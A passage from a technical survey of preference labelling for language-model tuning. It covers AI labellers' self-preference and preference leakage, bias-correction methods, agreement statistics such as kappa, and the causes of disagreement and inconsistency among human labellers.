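Qwen and Yi both gave related models about 7.6 points more support than other labellers did, although the obvious test makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. Familiarity may be part of the reason. Each word fragment of a related model's text was about twice as predictable to the labellers as other text, and accounting for this statistically removed 61% of the effect, but this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

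Not every model favours answers from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of more than 5,000 responses with those of trained people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models, but a small Llama 3 model underrated its own. In the tests for *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

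In preference tuning, both responses often come from the model being tuned, so a labeller's general preference for one model family favours neither. A preference for familiar text can still affect the label, because one response may be closer to what the labeller would have written. This preference matters more when a dataset pairs answers from different models.

### Why one labeller's mistakes don't cancel

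If a hundred people label a dataset and one of them slightly overrates bulleted lists, that bias affects about one pair in a hundred, and another labeller may dislike lists. If a single model with the same bias labels the whole dataset, it overrates lists in every pair that contains them. The tuned model can then learn this consistent preference and exaggerate it. People also share habits and guidelines, so the difference is one of degree.

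Asking the same model again doesn't reliably correct its labelling errors. If nine people each misjudge a quarter of pairs independently, their majority vote is wrong on only about 5%. But when Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting choices, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed.

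Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, put the problem in a formula. Each batch of labels pushes the model in some direction, and the formula gives the average squared error in that direction. For a batch of $N$ AI labels, and for a batch of $n$ human labels, the errors are

$$E_{\text{AI}} = B^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{AI}}^2}{N}, \qquad E_{\text{human}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{human}}^2}{n}$$

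The two $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much the push varies from one labelled pair to the next, and $B$ is the AI labeller's systematic bias. More AI labels shrink the second term of $E_{\text{AI}}$ but do not reduce $B^2$, so $n$ human labels do better than any number of AI labels once $n$ exceeds $\sigma_{\text{human}}^2/B^2$. That threshold is 100 human labels per batch if the bias is a tenth of $\sigma_{\text{human}}$, and 10,000 if it is a hundredth, in which case the developer may be better off with the AI. The formula treats human labels as the truth, so it leaves out any bias that people share.

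### Mixing human and AI labels

A developer with a few human labels and many AI labels could pool them. When Lee and colleagues did this for summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on human labels alone. The difference could be due to chance.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to estimate the AI's bias instead. The AI labels the human-labelled pairs as well, so each of those pairs has two labels. The corrected loss is

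$$L_{\text{corrected}} = L_{\text{AI pairs}} - \big(L_{\text{human pairs, AI labels}} - L_{\text{human pairs, human labels}}\big)$$

The bracketed term measures how much the loss changes when an AI label replaces a human one. Subtracting it removes the estimated bias from the much larger set of AI-labelled pairs. If the human-labelled pairs came from a different model, Xia and colleagues also give more weight to those that resemble the AI-labelled ones.

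They tested the correction by giving small AI labellers a known fault. These labellers agreed with clean labels on only 63–67% of pairs. The table shows win rates after DPO. In the two mixed conditions, 20% of the pairs had clean labels.

| Task | Labeller's added fault | Mixed labels (%) | Mixed labels with correction (%) | All clean labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | favours the first response | 83.1 | 86.8 | 89.9 |
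| Summaries | favours the longer response | 71.8 | 74.6 | 81.6 |
| Dialogue | favours text its own model finds likely | 57.0 | 59.7 | 64.5 |

Plain mixing left the policies well short of those trained on clean labels, and the correction recovered between about 30% and 55% of the gap. The dialogue gain is the least certain, because each dialogue win rate has a margin of error of 1.9 points, and the margins don't cover variation between training runs. A sentiment classifier supplied the clean labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks, so none came from people. The experiment is good evidence that a few reliable labels can partly correct a biased labeller, but it doesn't compare human labels with those of a current AI labeller.

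Frankel and colleagues point out that completely removing the bias in AI labels makes the result depend heavily on the human labels. If there are few human labels, their random variation dominates, however many AI labels the developer adds. The researchers' method leaves in some bias to reduce this variation. It gives human labels more weight when the AI's estimated bias is large and less when human labels are scarce. It outperformed earlier corrections on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

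### Preference leakage

Developers often also use AI models to evaluate a tuned model, and the evaluator may be related to the model that helped train it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated scores that result. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each write training answers for a separate copy of the same small model, and then each judge both copies.

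On average, each judge gave its own student a win rate 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' figures. If the mean were 50%, for example, the student's own judge would report about 62% and the other judge about 38%. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

The figure was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between responses the student had written, and the student was trained on those preference labels with DPO. This makes sense because a student that copies a model's answers picks up its style directly, while preference labels can only favour styles the student already produces.

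Much of the effect seems to come from style. In a later test, leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model rewrote the responses to neutralise their style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' text, so asking them to identify it is not a safeguard.

Leakage distorts the evaluation without changing the policy, but it can hide poor labels. Using a judge from another model family gives some protection. Xia and colleagues trained a summariser entirely on Claude Haiku's labels, and its win rate was 81.6% when Haiku judged it but 77.2% when GPT-6 Luna did.

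### A test at Baichuan

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) examines which side an AI labeller takes when people disagree about a pair. Two groups of people labelled 209 pairs of responses from a model made by the Chinese company Baichuan. One group was highly educated employees with several rounds of training, and the other was outside workers hired from the general public. Either group could call a tie. They agreed on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%, so in most disagreements one group saw a difference and the other didn't.

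GPT-4 labelled a smaller set of 85 pairs, which the researchers had deliberately weighted towards cases where the trained experts and outside workers disagreed. It agreed with the experts on 64% of these pairs and with the outside workers on 44%. In their main text, Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% agreement between outside workers and experts, and conclude that AI labels match experts' labels less well than outside workers' labels do. That comparison doesn't hold, because GPT-4 was given harder, more contested pairs.

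The figures for the 85 pairs are also difficult to reconcile. The experts disagreed with GPT-4 on 36% of pairs, but with both GPT-4 and the outside workers on only 9%, so on the other 27% the two human groups agreed with each other against GPT-4. All three must have agreed on at least another 35%, which means the human groups agreed on at least 62% of a sample meant to overrepresent their disagreements. Either the sample was only slightly weighted toward disagreements, or one of the figures measures something else.

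By raw percentages, GPT-4 agreed with the experts, Baichuan's trained staff, more often than with the outside workers. The pairs had no answer key, so this doesn't show that the experts or GPT-4 were right. On a mathematics question, agreement with the experts probably means that GPT-4 detected the same mistake. On a question of tone, it may only mean that GPT-4 and the experts favour the same style, and the outside workers' preferences may be closer to those of the people who will use the product. Testing pairs with known answers or breaking the results down by type of question could separate these explanations. The raw percentages also include agreement by luck, which chance-corrected measures remove.

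### Arguments for and against AI labels

The most obvious advantage of AI labellers is cost. At 2023 prices, Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label cost 6 cents, including a second query with the order reversed, and a human label 67 cents. Neither figure includes setting up the process. The lower cost also makes it affordable to collect new labels whenever the policy changes. A model applies the same instructions to every pair, without fatigue or time pressure. Its labels can also be at least as accurate as human ones. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected figures in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* showing that crowdworkers' labels on the MT-Bench questions disagreed with the reference labels 19–37% of the time, and AI labels 15–34%.

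Another advantage of AI labellers is that they follow written criteria, which a developer can change before relabelling everything. When Bai and colleagues trained their model for too long, it became preachy and told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to hostile questions. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Human labels collected under old instructions still reflect the old preferences, as Anthropic's evasive answers showed. Outsiders can also read and criticise 16 written principles, whereas they would struggle to infer a developer's aims from a hundred thousand human labels.

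Written criteria leave most of the judgement to the AI labeller. A principle that requires a "polite" answer doesn't define politeness, so the labeller relies on what it learned from its own training text and, often, from earlier labellers. The tuned model learns these preferences, although no one chose them for this purpose or wrote them down. If it later labels data for its successor, it can pass them on again. Human labellers have preferences too, but these vary from person to person, and a developer can recruit people from other backgrounds.

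The consistency of AI labels also makes their errors harder to notice. Repeated queries tend to reproduce the same mistake, and a related model used as a judge may rate the result highly. Finding the bias and applying either correction method both require labels from an independent source. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts set the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Independent labels for part of the dataset can be enough. In Xia and colleagues' summary experiment, correction using clean labels on one pair in twenty raised the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%.

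## How often labellers agree, and what counts as a wrong label

Most preference pairs have no answer key, so researchers usually judge labels by how often labellers agree. Using the agreement rate to work out how many labels are wrong is harder.

### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers choose the same response. Cohen's kappa compares it with the agreement that luck would produce:

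$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement rate, and $p_e$ is how often the two labellers would agree if each kept their overall share of choices but ignored the text. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two labellers compare a new model's responses with an old model's on 100 pairs. The table shows one test where the models are evenly matched and one where the new model is far better.

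| | Evenly matched | New model far better |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the new model | 45 | 90 |
| Only the first labeller prefers it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second labeller prefers it | 5 | 5 |
| Both prefer the old model | 45 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by luck | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |

In the second test, each labeller judged the old model better on five pairs, but they had none of those pairs in common. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use remembered preferences, gives a real example. Two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%, but kappa was 0. A low kappa can therefore occur because one answer was nearly always right, not because the labellers were careless.

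If a developer shuffles the order of the responses, labellers pick each position about half the time. They would then agree 50% of the time by chance, so kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

Counting ties can change agreement rates a lot. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), two people agreed on 81% of pairs when both picked a winner, but on only 63% when ties counted as a third answer. Similarly, in 63% of the disagreements among five labellers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

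### Published agreement figures

An agreement rate means little unless you know who was compared with whom. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, dismissed the weakest and left out pairs where someone had no preference. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement within their screened team and within a second, unscreened team. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and checked agreement only afterwards.

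Three recent sources cover other kinds of text. For *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people judged responses in emotional conversations.

| Text | Who was compared | Agreement (%) |
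|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, one model | labeller and researcher | 77 |
| Reddit summaries, same model | two researchers | 73 |
| Reddit summaries, training data | two labellers | 72 |
| InstructGPT responses | two screened labellers | 73 |
| InstructGPT responses | two unscreened labellers | 77 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | researcher and crowdworker | 63 |
| Professional work | two experts | 71 |
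| Research reports | two experts | 71 |
| Emotional conversations | two labellers | 58 |

Most of the agreement rates are close to 70–77% across very different tasks. More time and expertise don't guarantee more agreement. GDPval's experts spent an average of 109 minutes on each review and agreed about as often as people comparing short Reddit summaries.

The figures also depend on whether researchers compute them before or after checking or filtering the labels. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa on helpfulness ratings, which penalises large differences more than small ones, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after reviewers had checked the annotations. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 0.890 in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. This selection raises agreement by itself.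 If five people chose labels by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping those three would give perfect agreement on labels that contain no information. The effect is weaker on the six-point scale they used, but 0.890 still can't be compared with the unfiltered figures in the table.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each labeller finds it with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

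$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sqrt{2a-1}\big)$$

for labellers who do better than chance. Agreement of 73% implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, a flip rate of 16%. Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 76%. The flip rate is lower than the rate of disagreement because either labeller can be the one who made the mistake.

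For the Reddit summaries, the formula implies that the labellers were right more often than the researchers. Two researchers agreed on 73% of pairs, so each would be right 84% of the time. To agree with such researchers on 77% of pairs, the labellers would have to be right 90% of the time. This difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error is 4 points for the 73% figure and 2 points for the 77% figure. Still, anyone who took the researchers' choices as the truth would call 23% of the labels wrong, and in many of those cases the researchers could be the ones who were wrong.

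A model can match human labels more often than two people agree with each other, although some researchers treat human agreement as a ceiling. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* calls its experts' 71.4% agreement "a practical upper bound" for a model trained on its labels. But if the experts are each correct 83% of the time, as the formula implies, a perfect model would match one expert's label 83% of the time. A model can also exceed human agreement where no right answer exists. If 80% of people prefer response A, two random people agree 68% of the time, while a model that always picks A matches 80% of them. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of pairs without ties, while two people agreed on 81%.

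### Testing the assumptions

Stiennon and colleagues collected enough repeated labels to test whether labellers' errors are independent. In their training data, single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other just as often. If each labeller and researcher were independently right 83% of the time, a majority of three labellers would be right 92% of the time and match a researcher on 78% of pairs. The majority actually matched a researcher on 77%, so these labellers don't seem to have shared many mistakes that the researchers avoided.

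The test can't detect mistakes that labellers and researchers share, because those look like right answers. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links, and the researchers hadn't expected them to check facts. When two labellers agree on a wrong answer because neither clicked the link, the formula overstates their accuracy.

Estimating accuracy from agreement also gives too high a figure when some pairs are harder than others. Two of the researchers on the summary project agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest. In an extreme case, 46% of pairs would be obvious and labellers would guess on the rest. They would still agree 73% of the time, but their accuracy would be 73% instead of the estimated 84%. A majority vote wouldn't improve on pure guesses, so the gain from voting rules out that extreme for the summaries.

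The assumption that a right answer exists holds better for some tasks than others. The researchers' agreement rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. This suggests that many disagreements came from details one of them had missed, though people also give way in discussions. The assumption is much weaker for open-ended requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, attribute most disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, to ambiguous prompts and differences in taste rather than error. Among the research reports, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts. Two of AttuneBench's labellers agreed on 49% of pairs. No value of $p$ can produce a rate below 50%, although a figure this close could be due to chance.

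### What published noise rates compare

Gao and colleagues collected noise rates for preference labels from other papers, ranging from 15% to about 42%. They define a noisy label as one that disagrees with the truth, such as a domain expert's preference, but the original papers mostly didn't measure that. For example, two of the rates come from *UltraFeedback* (2023), which tested a reward model on human choices from WebGPT, a project on answering questions with web search, and Stanford Human Preferences, drawn from online forums.

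| Data | Noise rate (%) | Whose labels count as noisy | Whose labels count as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 19–37 | one person's | another person's |
| MT-Bench | 15–34 | GPT-4's | a person's |
| Reddit summaries | 22 | PaLM 2's | people's |
| WebGPT | 34.8 | a reward model's | people's |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3 | a reward model's | people's |

The MT-Bench figures are rates of disagreement between labellers, calculated without reference labels. GPT-4's lower rate therefore shows that it disagreed with people slightly less often than they disagreed with each other, not that it made fewer mistakes than they did. The lower end of each range leaves out ties and the upper end includes them. Gao and colleagues describe the human labellers as crowdworkers, but most were graduate students.

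When two sources of labels disagree, which one is wrong depends on which is treated as the truth. The reward model in *UltraFeedback* matched 65.2% of the human labels from WebGPT, and the other 34.8% could be counted as errors by either the model or the people. In their experiments with corrupted labels, Gao and colleagues treat a large reward model as the truth. This lets them set the share of flipped labels exactly, but a "correct" label is then one that matches what the model learned from human labels, including the mistakes in those labels.

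Using the majority as the truth gives another figure. If three labellers are each independently right 84% of the time, any two of them disagree on 27% of pairs, 16% of their labels are wrong, and 13% differ from the majority. A paper could report any of these as the noise rate.

Software can also flag suspicious labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the samples in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in the original HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's dialogues and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences.

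The 48% and 39% figures can't be rates of random error in pairwise choices. If 48% of the labels in Stanford Human Preferences were randomly reversed, even a perfect model would match only 52% of them, yet the reward model in *UltraFeedback* matched 73.7%. A 39% error rate in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data would likewise limit a model to 61%, but the same reward model matched 71%.

A likely explanation is that Pan and colleagues label single responses as good or bad. Their 321,600 samples from Anthropic's data are twice the number of training pairs, so each response in a pair seems to count as one sample. A good response may be rejected for a slightly better one, or a bad one chosen over something worse. A classifier that sees one response at a time will mark many such labels as wrong even if the labeller chose correctly. The three datasets with low figures have a separate score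 for each response, so the gap may reflect the format of the labels more than the care people took in giving them.

### Error or minority preference?

Suppose 80% of labels on a pair favour response A and 20% favour B. Everyone may prefer A, with a fifth of the labels being slips, or a fifth of people may really prefer B. A developer who assumes the B labels are slips will remove them, which would be a mistake if they reflect real preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a developer can't tell these two cases apart from single, anonymous choices between two responses, however many they collect. The labels would also split this way if 60% of people preferred A and the other 40% saw no difference but picked at random because the form requires a choice.

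A developer can collect helpful extra data by asking the same people to label the same pairs again, or by offering a "no difference" button. The table shows what each would reveal, assuming people don't remember their first answer.

| Cause of the 80–20 split | Two people disagree (%) | One person changes their answer (%) | Choose "no difference" if offered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, a fifth of labels are slips | 32 | 32 | 0 |
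| A fifth of people prefer B, no slips | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% see no difference and guess | 32 | 20 | 40 |

Saravanan and colleagues show that the second column minus the third measures lasting disagreement between people, and that it is zero if all the disagreement comes from slips. But repeats alone aren't always enough. If 11% of people preferred B and 11% of all labels were slips, the repeated labels would look the same as in the bottom row, and only the button would distinguish the two cases.

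Few preference datasets include repeat judgments by the same person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time. Without also knowing how often different people agree, we can't use that figure to separate slips from lasting differences between people. Separating them for any one pair would also take a great many labels. Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single labels per pair in their simulations, whereas most real pairs get one. A developer could more realistically estimate the average over thousands of pairs, which would show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences but not which labels to keep.

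Lasting disagreement can also come from false beliefs rather than different values. A labeller who believes a false claim will consistently choose the response that repeats it. Asking labellers for their reasons can help distinguish the two. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset in which people marked the words behind their decisions. Those who chose different labels had marked much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for those who chose the same label. They had evidently noticed the same things but applied different thresholds for hate speech, so misreading is unlikely to explain most of that disagreement.

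Information about the labellers can also help distinguish real differences of opinion from careless answers. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that looks for disagreement between known groups across many items. In simulations, it made this distinction and recovered most of the true labels for both groups, although the minority had supplied only a quarter as much data. It was less accurate for the minority, and some items had too few minority labellers to tell a different view from a careless answer.

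## Why labellers disagree with each other and with themselves

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs from two datasets to look for the causes of disagreement, which an agreement rate doesn't explain. Both datasets have several labels per pair, but their developers had previously released only the combined labels, which hide any disagreement.

### Contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

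Four people labelled each of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. The 189 labellers came from Prolific and judged an average of 225 pairs each. They picked the better response or called a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant.

In HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US crowdworkers from Scale AI scored the responses in 12,000 pairs, with three to five people per pair. Each person rated both responses for helpfulness from one to five rather than choosing between them, and Zhang and colleagues worked out the preference from the difference. They counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

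One study called a pair diverging if people disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. For example, a pair counts if one person finds A significantly better and another finds B slightly better, but not if both preferences are slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

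These rates alone don't show that people want different things, because random mistakes could also produce many contested pairs. If every pair had a right answer and each labeller randomly missed it 16% of the time, which is the error rate that 73% agreement implies, four labellers would be unanimous on only half of the pairs. Strong opposing preferences are harder to explain as close calls. In Zhang and colleagues' test samples of about 500 pairs per dataset, 15% of the MultiPref pairs and 12% of the HelpSteer2 pairs had labellers who significantly preferred opposite responses.

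### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because disagreement over a pair can have several causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | prompt has several reasonable readings | 20 | 22 |
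| Style | length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Style | format, such as lists and headings | 20 | 32 |
| Style | taste, mainly in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Style | technical depth | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | safety concerns | 16 | 0 |
| Refusals | what the model can or can't do | 4 | 4 |
| Refusals | one response complies and the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals | both refuse, in different ways | 20 | 0 |
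| Errors | mistakes in the responses | 14 | 24 |

Labellers can disagree when a task is unclear. In one prompt from HelpSteer2, the user tells the model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it agrees to pretend, prints the program's command prompt and asks what to do next. Someone who wanted to practise database commands would probably prefer the second, but the user doesn't state a purpose.

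Labellers can disagree over style. In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response covered factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Neither had an obvious mistake. Labellers can also disagree over refusals. When a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, one response declined, while the other called it a fascinating question and engaged with it.

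The example of an error involves a HelpSteer2 user who asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One response recommends a method for factoring numbers and the other a method for listing primes. Neither method finds a generator by itself, so a labeller who knows little number theory may judge the answers on their style.

The mix of causes depends on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals cause so much more disagreement in MultiPref than in HelpSteer2. The samples were small, so the larger percentages could be off by 10 percentage points or more.

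Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement isn't error, since they report that over 75% of disagreements involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. This evidence is indirect because they assigned the causes themselves and didn't ask the labellers. They agreed with each other moderately on the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, though this counts only exact matches between sets of causes.

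A bigger problem is that the errors in the table are mistakes in the responses, not mistakes by the labellers. Reading the responses can't reveal that a labeller clicked the wrong button. Since almost any two responses differ in length or format, a researcher could easily attribute the resulting disagreement to style. Zhang and colleagues didn't apply the same categories to pairs on which everyone agreed, which would have shown how common these differences are when labellers agree. The examples are good evidence that people could reasonably disagree about many of these pairs, but weaker evidence of why these labellers disagreed.

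### When both responses are acceptable

People may also disagree because they have to choose one of two responses when they would accept either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Having to choose one date would produce disagreement even among people who think both are defensible.

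Chua and colleagues therefore asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or unacceptable and explain why. They used 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions, each with three responses and three people judging them. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three responses had majority support.

Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support. So the 79% figure shows that people were often satisfied with several answers, but not that each answer reflected a different cultural viewpoint. The written explanations are better evidence of cultural differences, and some give local or practical reasons for accepting a response that a single-winner rule would discard.

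### Changing the labelling task

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement depends on the responses, the labellers or the form of the task. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The labellers were 33 computer science graduate students, who had an hour of training but no definition of "quality".

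Two students judged each pair in two tasks. In one, they scored each response separately from one to five, and in the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither. They did the tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled. Dsouza and Kovatchev then turned the separate scores into preferences to compare the two tasks. The table counts "neither" as a third answer, so in some of the remaining pairs one student chose a response and the other chose "neither".

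| Comparison | Same answer (%) | Opposite responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, both choosing | 59 | 19 |
| Two students, both scoring | 54 | 14 |
| One student, choosing and scoring | 60 | 12 |

Students matched their own answers across tasks about as often as they matched another student's in the same task. They reversed their own preference less often than two students chose opposite responses, and most of their changes were between having a preference and having none. Pairwise choices weren't clearly more consistent than separate scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.43 for the choices and 0.48 for the scores. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had found comparisons much easier to make consistently.

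The two tasks also produced disagreement about mostly different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two labels were at least three points apart. Only about a quarter of the ambiguous items in one task were also ambiguous in the other. If the tasks were unrelated, the overlap would be roughly 11–15%, depending on how one counts the two scores in each pair. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of labelling depends more on the task than on the item.

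The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the students never repeated the same task. Some of their changes could be ordinary inconsistency that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same. Two labels are also too few to identify a contested item reliably, because a pair that splits people 80–20 could easily seem contested in one round and settled in the next.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared the students with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models agreed with each other more than the students did. They strongly disagreed on only a few items, and almost none of these were items that divided the students. A developer therefore can't use disagreement between models like these to find the pairs that people would dispute.

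### How often people change their own choices

A direct test of consistency is to give someone the same pair again. In the three-day repeat for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people made the same choice 68% of the time. The strength of the original preference seemed to matter. People repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had called "much better" (74%), but only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. A move to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal.

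These labellers worked with prompts from their own ChatGPT history, an advantage that contractors lack, but they still changed about a third of their choices. The researchers considered slight preferences too unreliable and tested their reward model only on clear ones, which left 291 of the 673 pairs where people had picked a winner.

Another way to test labellers' consistency is to swap the order of the two responses. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied AI judges, but also applied their tests to people. Each question had six answers, and the judges compared every pair in both orders. On the harder set, where one model wrote all six answers, people's judgements conflicted on 33% of pairs, including cases where someone picked a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. If nobody called ties or favoured a position,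 reversing 21% of judgements at random would produce the same conflict rate.

People's choices also didn't always form a ranking. Someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three choices, so a reward model has to contradict at least one of them. On the harder questions, an average of 6.5 of the 30 judgements on a set of six answers would have had to change to fit a ranking. Haste probably doesn't fully explain this, since 20 graduate-level researchers in a timing test spent an average of 10.4 minutes on each comparison in this set.

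People may not notice when a record of their choice is wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped some of the preferences people had expressed between unfamiliar texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Psychologists call this choice blindness. It suggests that asking labellers to confirm their earlier labels is a poor way to find mistakes. It doesn't show that people would choose differently if they read the texts again, because they may have forgotten their choice or trusted the record.

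In the repeat and order tests, people changed about a third of their judgements. In published figures for other datasets, two people typically disagree on 23–30% of pairs. The tasks and the treatment of ties differ too much for a direct comparison, but some of the apparent disagreement between people is probably due to people being inconsistent with themselves.

### Do labels record real preferences?

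A label can also be inconsistent because the labeller had no settled preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common enough to change how developers should collect labels. Their argument has five steps:

1. Preference tuning assumes that labellers have preferences about the responses and that the labelling task captures them.
2. People often answer questions without having an opinion, form an opinion while answering, or interpret the question in their own way.
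3. This is more likely when a question is ambiguous, unfamiliar or about values, and alignment depends heavily on such questions.
4. A real preference should usually survive a repeat of the question or a change in wording that leaves its meaning intact, so researchers can test for one.
5. Developers should therefore test whether labels reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

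Ghafouri and colleagues base the second step on decades of behavioural research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Later experiments found that people may prefer one option in a direct choice but rate the other higher when they judge each separately. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, though the two mean the same thing.

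The argument applies to some labels more than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are more concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

Ghafouri and colleagues divide labels into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to choose. A constructed preference is a judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the context. A measurement artifact comes from a problem with the task, such as confusion about the scale or careless reading. A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, and fix the tasks that produce measurement artifacts. Constructed preferences need better questions and cautious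 use. Genuine preferences are suitable for training, even when they differ between people.

Showing a labeller the same pair twice can't reveal every problem. One labeller may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could label consistently while answering a different question from the others. The developer could mistake the resulting disagreement for a conflict of values, when clearer instructions might remove much of it.

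### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset of slider ratings. They found 44 cases where one person had rated an identical response to the same prompt more than once and the ratings differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. They then judged which of the four types best explained each case.

| Type | Cases | Example | One person's ratings |
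|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | agreement with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

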